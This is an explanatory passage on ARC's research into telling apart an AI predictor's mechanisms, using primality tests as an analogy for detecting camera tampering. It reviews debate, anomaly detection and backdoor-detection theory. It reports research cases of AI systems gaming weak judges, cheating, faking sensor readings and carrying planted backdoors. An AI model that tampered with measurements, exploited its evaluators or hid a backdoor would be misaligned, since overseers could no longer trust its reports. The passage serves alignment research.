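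A prime passes the test because it has no smaller factors to detect. The number 561 has three prime factors, but it passes because the effects that would normally reveal those factors cancel out. Christiano regards these as clearly distinct mechanisms, since Carmichael numbers such as 561 pass by coincidence and do not resemble numbers that are nearly prime.

Primes and the composites that pass the test for every *a* arguably do so by one mechanism, though. A whole number *n* greater than 1 passes for every *a* exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime *p* that divides *n*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is *n* itself. Christiano left room for this kind of answer when he asked for counterexamples in the Alignment Research Center's discussion. If an explanation treats two cases separately, he wanted a general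 way to find either an efficient algorithm that distinguishes them or a better explanation that unites them. But this shared condition would be little help to an overseer who wanted primes and got 561, which is composite.

### A test that separates the two cases

The Rabin-Miller test uses the intermediate powers computed on the way to *a*^(*n*−1). If *n* is an odd prime and *a* is not a multiple of it, *a*^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Since *n* − 1 is even, halving the exponent must give a square root of 1 modulo *n*.

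Modulo a prime *p*, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. This is because if *x*² ≡ 1, then *p* divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The test therefore keeps halving the exponent as long as the result is 1 and the exponent is even. If it finds a square root of 1 that is neither 1 nor −1, the number is composite.

For *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the exponent 560 halves four times, down to 35:

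| Exponent | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of that power of 2 after division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test to base 2. The square root of 2⁵⁶⁰, 2²⁸⁰, also leaves 1, which is consistent with 561 being prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. The only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1 (here equivalent to 560), so 561 is composite.

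In this case the test also finds factors of 561, which the Fermat test did not reveal. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561 but neither 66 nor 68 is, each must share a factor greater than 1 with 561. The largest common factor of 66 and 561 is 33, that of 68 and 561 is 17, and 33 × 17 = 561.

For any odd composite number, a random choice of *a* has a reasonably high probability of revealing that the number is composite. A single choice can fail, but a few repetitions are enough in practice. Running Rabin-Miller on numbers that pass the Fermat test is therefore an efficient discriminator between primes and Carmichael numbers, so primality testing is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

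### Whether training would find the better test

Anyone who had only the Fermat primality test could easily have been unable to tell the mechanisms apart. Christiano points out that people had no stronger tests for many years, until the 1970s. He imagines training a network by gradient descent, the usual method of improving a network through many small adjustments to its weights, and ending up with the Fermat test inside it. Rabin-Miller, a stronger test, looks similar on paper, but there is no obvious automatic way to turn one into the other. Rabin-Miller is also more complicated, so it could be much harder to learn than the Fermat test.

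A general method of discovery would have to improve the Fermat test without using facts about numbers. Given the test, an explanation of why primes pass it and perhaps some extra guidance, the method would have to return a test that rejects Carmichael numbers. Christiano called this "a tall order" and observed that people would in effect learn from the method something fundamental about primes that mathematicians took a long time to learn.

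He suggested using length as a rough measure of whether finding a discriminator is feasible. If a discriminator takes roughly as many bits to specify as the model, or fewer, perhaps a search that could find the model could also find the discriminator. The obfuscated network meets this standard because it too has to contain the secret key and is therefore longer than the program that undoes the scrambling. ARC made a similar argument about explanations. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random or exhaustive search would take no longer to find it than to find the model.

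The argument from length has gaps. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in the simulation might mean describing a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules. ARC's answer for gliders is that they matter only because the grid is large enough for them to arise by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them just as quickly. Nobody has shown that a similar argument works for every model. Even where a discriminator is short, one learning problem might be much easier than the other for gradient descent, since it improves a network step by step and does not try candidates in order of length.

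Primality is a severe test of the idea because the Fermat test is so short that it leaves very little room for additional instructions. Christiano imagined adding a pointer to certain parts of the calculation and an instruction to randomise them. If this addition took fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, it would be strong evidence that a search could find the better test as quickly as the weaker one. He had no such addition, but he thought one might exist, particularly for a randomised version of the AKS test.

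AKS replaces the number *a* with an expression containing a symbol *X*. If *n* is prime, then

(*a* + *X*)*ⁿ* ≡ *a* + *Xⁿ* (mod *n*),

where the coefficients of each power of *X* have to match. For *n* = 3, the left side expands to *a*³ + 3*a*²*X* + 3*aX*² + *X*³. The two middle terms vanish modulo 3, and *a*³ ≡ *a* by Fermat's theorem. The middle coefficients vanish in the same way for any prime.

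For 561, not all of these coefficients vanish. With *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ is 561 × 560 × 559 ÷ 6. This is a multiple of 561 only if 560 × 559 ÷ 6 is a whole number, and it isn't, because 560 × 559 = 313,040 is not divisible by 6. So 561 satisfies Fermat's condition for every number *a* but fails the version that includes the symbol *X*.

Checking every coefficient is impractical for large *n* because there are *n* + 1 of them. The randomised test therefore sets *Xʳ* = 1 for some small *r*. This reduces higher powers of *X* to lower ones, so at most *r* terms remain, and repeated squaring works as before. A composite number still fails the test with high probability.

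This is close to the Fermat test with *a* + *X* in place of *a*, which may be why a short set of instructions seems more plausible here than for Rabin-Miller. But noticing that resemblance is much easier for someone who already knows the answer than for a procedure that has to find it. Christiano said an automatic method for this one example would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

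Obfuscation makes discovery harder still, because a scrambled network could defeat any analysis of its finished weights. ARC hopes to avoid this by watching the network during training and recording new structure as it enters the weights. For primality, this would mean observing how the Fermat test formed as well as examining the finished test. This might help with a network that became hard to read during training, but it is less clear that it would help with the Fermat test, whose few steps are already easy to read.

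### From prime numbers to cameras

Christiano's analogy with sensor tampering maps onto the SmartVault as follows.

| Primality testing | The SmartVault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts footage of a diamond |
| The number is prime | The plan keeps the diamond safe |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan corrupts the camera |
| People form the idea of a prime to explain why numbers pass | People form the idea of a safe diamond to explain the footage |
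| A search looks for a number that passes and has some further property *P* | A search looks for a workable plan with good footage |
| Rabin-Miller or AKS separates the two cases | A discriminator separates guarding from tampering |

Searching makes a rare exception dangerous. Carmichael numbers are so uncommon that someone testing large numbers at random could reasonably ignore them. But suppose the task is to find a number that passes the test and also has property *P*, where *P* is rare among primes and common among composites. In the extreme case where *P* is "a multiple of 11 greater than 11", no prime qualifies, so any number that has *P* and passes for every *a* must be a Carmichael number, such as 561. The corresponding danger in the vault is that workable plans for guarding the diamond become scarce while workable plans for tampering remain common.

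The analogy is weakest where it compares the predictor with the Fermat test. Christiano suggested that being prime may lack interesting internal structure and be more like a raw fact about the world. The Fermat test multiplies and takes remainders, and never needs to represent a factor. A predictor that forecasts footage of a vault, by contrast, has to account for the room, the thief, the camera and how they interact. It would be strange if it could do all this in detail, yet there were no efficient way to recognise camera tampering from its calculations. For this reason, Christiano considered whether such a model could be said to "know" what it was doing.

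A Carmichael number passes the Fermat primality test because several divisibility conditions happen to hold at once, whereas tampered footage looks coherent because someone made it look that way. A discriminator could therefore look for signs of the forger in the predictor's computation. This gives some reason to think tampering is easier to detect than a Carmichael number, but the predictor might have learned shortcuts that forecast the right footage without representing the forgery in an easily recoverable form.

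### Counterexamples and later attempts

Christiano asked for counterexamples in the form of a specific circuit with two distinct mechanisms that no efficient discriminator can tell apart. Other researchers in the discussion held by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested less precise ways that ARC's plan for discovery might fail.

Ramana Kumar worried that an explanation of the predictor could cover both normal and abnormal cases. Suppose a group of circuits behaves on trusted examples as if it represented the fact that objects stay where they are, but really tracks something slightly different. On a new input, the same circuits might still explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond even though the diamond is gone. Christiano was interested but did not think this could happen. He asked what would be going on in the room and which part of the predictor could capture both the old regularity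 and the new event, details that Kumar's description did not include.

Vikrant Varma proposed a model whose deceptive reasoning already contributes to its behaviour in training, so that any explanation of its normal outputs has to include deception. Christiano replied that on the trusted examples the model always concludes that it should tell the truth. An explanation could therefore replace that step with a fixed answer, "tell the truth", and still account for the training behaviour. That explanation would not account for a later lie, so the overseer would flag it. This reply depends on isolating the decision as a separate step, which may be harder in a trained network than in a verbal description of the model's reasoning.

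Kumar also objected that ARC's approach was unfalsifiable. He thought a counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for its forecast still applies, and that these two conditions directly conflict. Primality testing avoids this difficulty because nobody has to decide what the Fermat test "knows". There is a definite answer to whether 561 is prime, and to whether a proposed discriminator gets it right.

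Later work at ARC has made a neighbouring claim precise. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* concerns reversible circuits, in which the output always determines the input. The circuits take 3*n* bits and return 3*n* bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in *n* zeros leads to an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if a circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is roughly

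(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, a random circuit has the property with probability of about one in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit that does have it presumably has some structure that explains why. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits.

An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could do well on those by trying a few inputs and ignoring the circuit's structure. ARC changed the conjecture to avoid this, but acknowledges that a clever form of sampling might make the new version trivial too.

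Proving the conjecture would still leave open whether distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. The conjecture is that a surprising fact about a whole circuit has a short explanation that a computer can check. Even if this is true, there may be no efficient way to find the explanation, and the explanation may not identify which of two mechanisms was at work on a particular input. For example, the proof that all primes pass the Fermat test is short and easy to check, but it doesn't help distinguish primes from 561, a composite number that passes the test for every base coprime to it.

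In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano similarly distinguished whether explanations exist from whether they can be found. He thought it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but put the chance that these are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves at "less than 50-50". For example, he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solved randomly generated maths problems, but could not predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the surprising patterns they found by hand. ARC is betting that gradient descent can likewise find explanations for the patterns it finds, though the history of primality testing suggests that an explanation may arrive long after the pattern is in use.

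## Which alignment methods depend on telling mechanisms apart

An overseer who can't tell guarding from tampering can't use some alignment methods at all and can use others only in a weaker form. How well a method still works depends on which claim it needs: that an efficient discriminator exists, that training can produce one from labelled examples, or that someone can find one without labels. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, reviewed the main approaches and argued that almost all of them are in trouble if even the first claim is false.

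### Training an honest reporter

People supply the predictor and questions they can answer themselves, and the reporter has to learn the discriminator. The reporter can answer honestly about a tampering plan only if it can work out from the predictor's computation that the camera is corrupt. The method therefore depends on the learning claim being true.

Most work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns a different problem, how to make training favour an honest reporter over one that imitates human judgment. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee this. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it against the truth, and can reward only answers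 that look right given the measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every change to its environment, such as a wind gauge getting stuck at zero. An agent that works out what its evaluators will accept can meet that standard without being honest. A training strategy that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others may therefore produce such an agent, even if the evaluators made no mistakes during training.

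The theorem shows only that strategies that depend on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. Training might still favour honesty in practice, or developers might use the network's internals to select for it.

No such workaround exists if the learning claim is false. Rewarding a network for identifying primes would achieve little if there were no simple, efficient primality test. Similarly, if no efficient algorithm recognises tampering, gradient descent could not produce an honest reporter, even with a loss function that gave honest answers the best possible score. Christiano called the ELK approaches "complete non-starters" in that case. ARC adds that "eliciting" would be the wrong word, because in an important sense the model would not know that it was tampering.

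An overseer with perfect labels could tell the two failures apart, because the labels could correct a reporter that had learned to imitate people but not one that had to make an unlearnable distinction. Real overseers lack such labels, so they would see the same reassuring answers with both failures.

### Understanding the network

Interpretability researchers start from the weights and activations, and don't need a loss function that rewards honesty. In a deliberately simple example from ARC, a researcher finds a neuron that seems to represent whether a person is in front of the camera. She confirms that the predictor forecasts a face when the neuron is active, and that the neuron fires when she would expect a person to be there. If the neuron captures the predictor's belief about people, it should stay off when the forecast face comes from a hacked camera, which makes it the discriminator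 she needs. ARC doesn't expect to find a single "human neuron", but a researcher would face the same task if the belief were spread across many neurons or encoded in a complicated function of them.

This works without a loss function, but it still requires an algorithm for telling the mechanisms apart. Understanding exactly why 561 passes the Fermat test does not by itself give a mathematician a fast way to separate large primes from large Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a researcher who could describe every part of a predictor might still be unable to tell whether a particular plan's good footage came from tampering.

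Interpretability requires, at a minimum, that the network contain a signal that distinguishes the mechanisms. In practice, a researcher who has no labelled examples of the worst tampering also needs another way to find that signal.

ARC considers its goal modest by the standards of interpretability. Many researchers want explanations that people can understand, but ARC would accept an explanation of GPT-3 with as many parameters as the model itself, 175 billion. It therefore tentatively expects that whatever blocks its plan would also block interpretability. ARC acknowledges that this may not follow, because its plan may require explanations to meet a formal standard, and an informal explanation could be useful without meeting it. So a failure to find formal explanations would be less damaging to interpretability than the lack of any efficient discriminator.

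### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires the least from its users, who supply only a model and a trusted set. An algorithm has to explain the model's normal behaviour from those, so the method depends on discovery, the strongest of the three claims.

The explanation also has to be specific enough. "The predictor forecasts a face when something puts a face on the camera feed" is true of both every trusted example and a hacked camera, so a detector that used it would never raise an alarm. ARC therefore separates the conjecture that one can efficiently find a discriminator between good and bad actions from the conjecture that one can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish them. If only the second conjecture fails, an overseer with good labels might still train a classifier, but anomaly detection would not work in general. If no efficient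 discriminator exists, neither approach would work.

Even if the research fails in the worst case, ARC thinks it could still yield algorithms that find explanations in many real models, and give interpretability researchers a precise goal to measure their progress against. But for a general solution, ARC would then have to find something special about tampering other than its distinct mechanism.

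### Debate and amplification

Some methods try to replace inspection of the network with reasons a person can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two agents to take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI assistants, and a model learns to produce the combined answer directly.

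In a debate about the SmartVault, one debater would defend a plan and the other would argue that it corrupts the camera. This could work well if the plan came from reasoning that the critic can follow. But if the best argument for the plan is that a learned predictor forecasts good footage, the debaters must argue about why it does, and without an efficient discriminator neither can tell. Christiano expected people to respond by searching for hypotheses about the world that a human can understand with AI help. He thought the best hypotheses would be opaque predictors, which brings back the problem of getting honest reports from them.

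Debate can fail more safely, however, because a judge can reject any plan that nobody can justify in terms the judge understands. The resulting system would miss many good plans and be less competitive than systems that used the predictor freely, but it need not tamper with anything. Christiano considered this an advantage but warned that a large enough loss of competitiveness could itself be catastrophic if developers did not coordinate.

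Some evidence now suggests that debate helps a weak judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model rewarded for matching the reference answer reached 77.3%.

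The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes judge exploitation as an open challenge. A critic can check a maths solution for a wrong step, but the hard case for oversight is a forecast whose basis no critic can recover.

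### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often support a false conclusion with a long argument in which almost every step was correct. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not find the bad step, a problem called *obfuscated arguments*.

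Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits the claim into "there is none below *X*" and "there is none above *X*". The honest debater can run a primality test and be confident that factors exist, but can't reliably pick a false half without being able to factor the number. If the debaters keep halving the ranges, 20 rounds produce about a million ranges (2²⁰). At most two contain a prime factor, so a random challenge has at best about one chance in 500,000 of exposing the lie.

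The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. If the honest side offers a proof that the primality test works, the dishonest side can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and nearly every step that anyone checks in either one is fine. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to defeat debate, since a judge might learn that errors in the proof are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. They worried more about the physics questions, where they saw no obvious way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Their honest arguments were also fragile. An argument already had around 30 subclaims when less than half of its tree was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single subclaim to side with the honest debater.

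In these cases the debaters can distinguish true conclusions from false ones but have no way to show the judge which are true. Obfuscated arguments could therefore undermine debate even if AI systems could easily recognise every tampering plan. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can be infeasibly long in a form a human can judge. So debate needs both a discriminator that training can produce and an argument, checkable with reasonable effort, that the discriminator is right.

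### What prover-estimator debate assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains from his error only if she is right about the direction. A human judges the last subclaim.

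Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 0.01, so Alice gains very little from a flaw she cannot locate herself.

The guarantee that an honest Alice can win rests on two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *provability*. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ, however the errors are correlated.

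Evidence from many studies can be stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 10, and it increases with each added step.

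Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. An honest Bob can still win on average against a lying Alice, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore stays safe but is less useful, because it rejects good plans that nobody can defend with a stable argument.

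The proof also leaves open whether training will work. Over *d* rounds, an honest Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on most questions. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1/4,096, which is a weak signal to learn from. Bob's winning strategy is a circuit not too much larger than Alice's if each claim has few subclaims, but its size grows exponentially with their number. The proof constructs that circuit using the true answers, which in general nobody can compute, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have shown that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him. They also corrected their main theorem after an early version defined stability incorrectly. The corrected version limits the overall probability of error in each subclaim, while the old one used conditional probabilities.

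*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice answers her own subclaims, and Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he checks one subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter most. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support some view, and so most of them do. If most do not, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of those 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50.

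Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier protocol gave guarantees only on average and needed a Bob adapted to a particular Alice.

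Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. Fragile arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to judge unless someone finds another way to use human judgment. Both protocols also assume that an honest Alice can answer her own subclaims, so neither supplies a missing discriminator. If one subclaim is "the predictor's forecast does not depend on a hacked camera" and no efficient method can settle it, the guarantee for honest debaters no longer applies.

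### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, people train AI helpers on tasks that they can evaluate, then use those helpers to evaluate harder tasks. Helpers could search the vault's logs, test its cameras and look for signs of a break-in before the team rated a plan's result. If the team can find out what happened, it does not need to know why the predictor predicted a good result for the plan.

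That makes the method the least dependent on a discriminator, but it works only if people and their helpers can protect the sensors. Christiano thought this very plausible, though he expected it to require substantial further assumptions about the real world. An attacker may have the advantage, since it could plan with a powerful opaque predictor that the defenders cannot safely use. Better sensors may not be enough either. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that some kinds of tampering would not show up on any possible sensor. Much depends on deployment, because a system that rarely has a chance to tamper with its own measurements is easier to guard against.

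If the protection fails, recursive reward modelling is more dangerous than debate. A debate judge who receives no convincing argument can reject the plan, but a team with corrupted measurements has good reason to rate it highly, and training then reinforces the tampering.

### Does competence require an opaque predictor?

Christiano extended his argument to research with no mention of discriminators, including work on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, how training shapes a model's values, and whether models act from habit instead of maximising anything. His premise is that planning against a sophisticated predictor is an effective way to decide. If so, developers will either build systems that plan this way openly or train networks that learn to do so internally, and both will have to choose between plans whose predicted results look equally good.

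Even an AI that sincerely wanted to protect the diamond could pick a tampering plan if it had only forecast footage to judge by. Similarly, a mathematician who wants a prime number and has only the Fermat test can sincerely report a Carmichael number, which is composite but can pass the test.

Tampering becomes more likely as the honest task gets harder. Suppose one plan in a million guards the diamond and one in a billion fakes the footage. A system that tries plans at random and takes the first that produces good footage will tamper about once in a thousand searches. If thieves improve until only one plan in a trillion guards the diamond, the same system will tamper about 999 times in a thousand, with no change in its motives. ARC expects a shift like this if keeping people safe becomes steadily harder, for instance because hostile AI systems grow more sophisticated.

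But one way the premise could fail is that competent systems might not search so widely. A system that mostly adapted plans people already use would seldom come across an exotic way to fool a camera, and research on habits and training biases could help establish whether networks behave like this. That research would mostly be testing whether Christiano's obstacle exists, rather than running into it. Christiano would presumably answer that a wider search finds better plans and gives its users an advantage. His argument depends heavily on the size of that advantage, which he did not estimate.

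The predictor might also be less opaque than the argument requires, because it is hard to see how it could forecast tampering in detail without representing it. Christiano still would not exclude unknowing tampering from alignment failures, because "knowledge" is too vague a word to settle the question and the people in the story are disempowered either way.

METR found cheating in current models that left readable traces. This is limited evidence against the premise, because reviewers who rely on such traces will miss any cheating that doesn't leave them.

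Christiano's wider claim is most convincing for methods meant to keep working however capable AI becomes. If searching against opaque forecasts remains an advantage, those methods need either a discriminator or some further fact about tampering. He allowed that the problem might be manageable for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems. During that time, work on values and training biases could reduce the risk without a discriminator. The table assumes the harder case, in which the best plans come from an opaque predictor.

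| Method | Where it needs a discriminator | Claim needed | Result if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | Inside the reporter, when it answers a question | Learning, plus training that favours honesty | No loss function produces an honest reporter |
| Interpretability | When a researcher judges a particular plan | Existence, and in practice something close to discovery | Researchers may understand the parts but miss the tampering |
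| Mechanistic anomaly detection | When the detector compares a new input with the normal explanation | Discovery | The detector misses tampering or flags harmless cases |
| Debate and amplification | When someone must justify trusting the predictor's forecast | Learning, plus an argument that a judge can check | The system rejects good plans and becomes uncompetitive |
| Recursive reward modelling | When the team rates a result, if tampering can fool its sensors | None if the sensors hold; otherwise learning | Training rewards tampering |
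| Shaping values or training biases | When the trained system chooses between plans | Learning | A well-meaning system can tamper unknowingly |

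## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, and its *trigger* is the input that sets it off. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might judge mail correctly except that it lets through any message containing a certain odd phrase. It would pass a legitimate message and a triggered one for different reasons, and whoever planted the backdoor would know which was which. This makes backdoors a clean test for a discriminator, because the two mechanisms are distinct by construction and anyone can check the discriminator's answers.

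The Alignment Research Center recommended backdoors as a test for this reason, and because researchers can plant them even in very small models. It suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. Christiano thought being confident that the defender would win on those terms would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. Researchers test detectors on networks with planted backdoors, but only a proof can cover every possible attacker.

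### Finding a backdoor and recognising its trigger

An overseer could check a model for backdoors before using it, or check each input as it arrives to see whether it is a trigger. The Alignment Research Center expects the second to be far easier, because the overseer already has the input and only has to judge it.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used digital signatures to plant a backdoor in models trained by one particular method. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that someone with the secret key can slightly alter any input to change what the model does with it. No defender with a feasible amount of computation can tell the backdoored model from an ordinary one, even with full access to its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also found a defence that can be applied when the input arrives, which averages the model's answers over small random changes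 to that input. This defence requires the model to satisfy a smoothness assumption.

Recognising triggers would be enough for the SmartVault, because the owner has to reject a tampering plan when the planner proposes it and does not need a list of all such plans in advance.

### The rules of the game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled recognizing triggers as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses functions that take *n* bits and return 0 or 1, all from a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The defender first commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. The game then runs as follows.

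1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but a random input may reveal a difference with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with *x*\*.
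5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender has a complete description of the function they received, and can draw more random inputs and see its outputs on them. They win if they accept the clean pair or reject the backdoored one. They also win in the backdoored case if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

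The trigger *x*\* has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that disagree at *x*\* and treat either one as the original, so nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

A random trigger does not help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing *f*. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ten-bit inputs, and every function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who saw *x*\* first could make it the special input of *f*, then remove this backdoor to produce the "tampered" function *f*\*, giving it some other special input at random. Whichever function the coin selected, its special input would be random and unrelated to the random input the defender received with it, so the defender could do essentially no better than guess.

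Under the actual rules, the attacker has to fix *f* before the random input *x*\* is drawn. *f* almost certainly outputs 0 on *x*\*, so *f*\* has to output 1 there, which makes *x*\* the special input of *f*\*. The defender can reject whenever the output on *x*\* is 1. This fails only when *x*\* is the special input of *f*, about once in 1,024 games.

### Defence with unlimited computation

The class's *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* almost entirely determines how well a defender with unlimited time can do. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class in the last example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two inputs. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

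Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best strategy wins with probability between

1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε,

except that neither bound falls below one half. With *d* = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of games, and an attacker can hold them to at most 99.95%. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/*d*.

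The attacker's side of the proof uses a set of *d* inputs on which the function class can produce every pattern of outputs. The attacker picks one of these patterns at random as the original function and flips its value at the trigger. The result is also in the class and just as likely to have been picked as the original, so the defender cannot tell which of the two it has. This is allowed only if each input has a probability of at most ε, so when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, the *d* inputs together make up only a small part of the distribution.

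The defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the suspicious input. They draw a batch of random inputs, label them with the function they received, and train a new function on the batch. They repeat this with fresh batches and take a majority vote of the trained functions on the suspicious input. They reject the input if the majority output differs from that of the function they received.

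In the example above, each batch would contain about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a batch includes any input on which *f* and *f*\* differ is at most 200,000 × 0.000001, or 20%. The other batches contain no evidence of the backdoor, and from such a batch the best known learning method predicts *f* on a random input with an error rate of at most 0.5%. Over 1,000 batches, there is less than a 1% chance that a quarter or more include an input on which the functions differ, so the clean batches usually determine the outcome of the vote. This step also relies on the trigger being random, since an attacker who could choose it freely would pick an input that the learner tends to get wrong.

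For large models, the guarantee applies only if *f* and *f*\* differ on very few inputs. If a network's VC dimension were a billion, 99% confidence would require them to differ on fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion. Neural networks usually learn much better than VC theory predicts, and ARC notes that the voting strategy would benefit from this.

### Defence in a reasonable time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below one over some polynomial.

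Efficient learning is enough for this. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. A defender with such an algorithm can use it in place of the slow learner and vote as before. The algorithm learns the original function from that function's own outputs, whereas the learning claim about discriminators concerns examples that people have labelled by mechanism.

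However, a class of functions can be efficiently defended without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2*ⁿ* functions whose outputs are stored in separate parts of one huge random table. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, because each new output is a random bit, independent of those already seen. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal *f*\* and the defender can accept everything.

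The defender's win here is trivial, so Christiano and colleagues extended the class by letting each function overwrite its answer on one chosen input. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor. The defender still wins by reading the function's description and checking whether the input is the overwritten one, even though the functions are as hard to learn as before.

The example is contrived, and the proof gives every program free access to the random table, which would be far too large to store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. They do not know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

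### Reading the path through a decision tree

Decision trees come closest. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, going left or right each time, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check for a backdoor just by measuring the length of the suspicious input's path.

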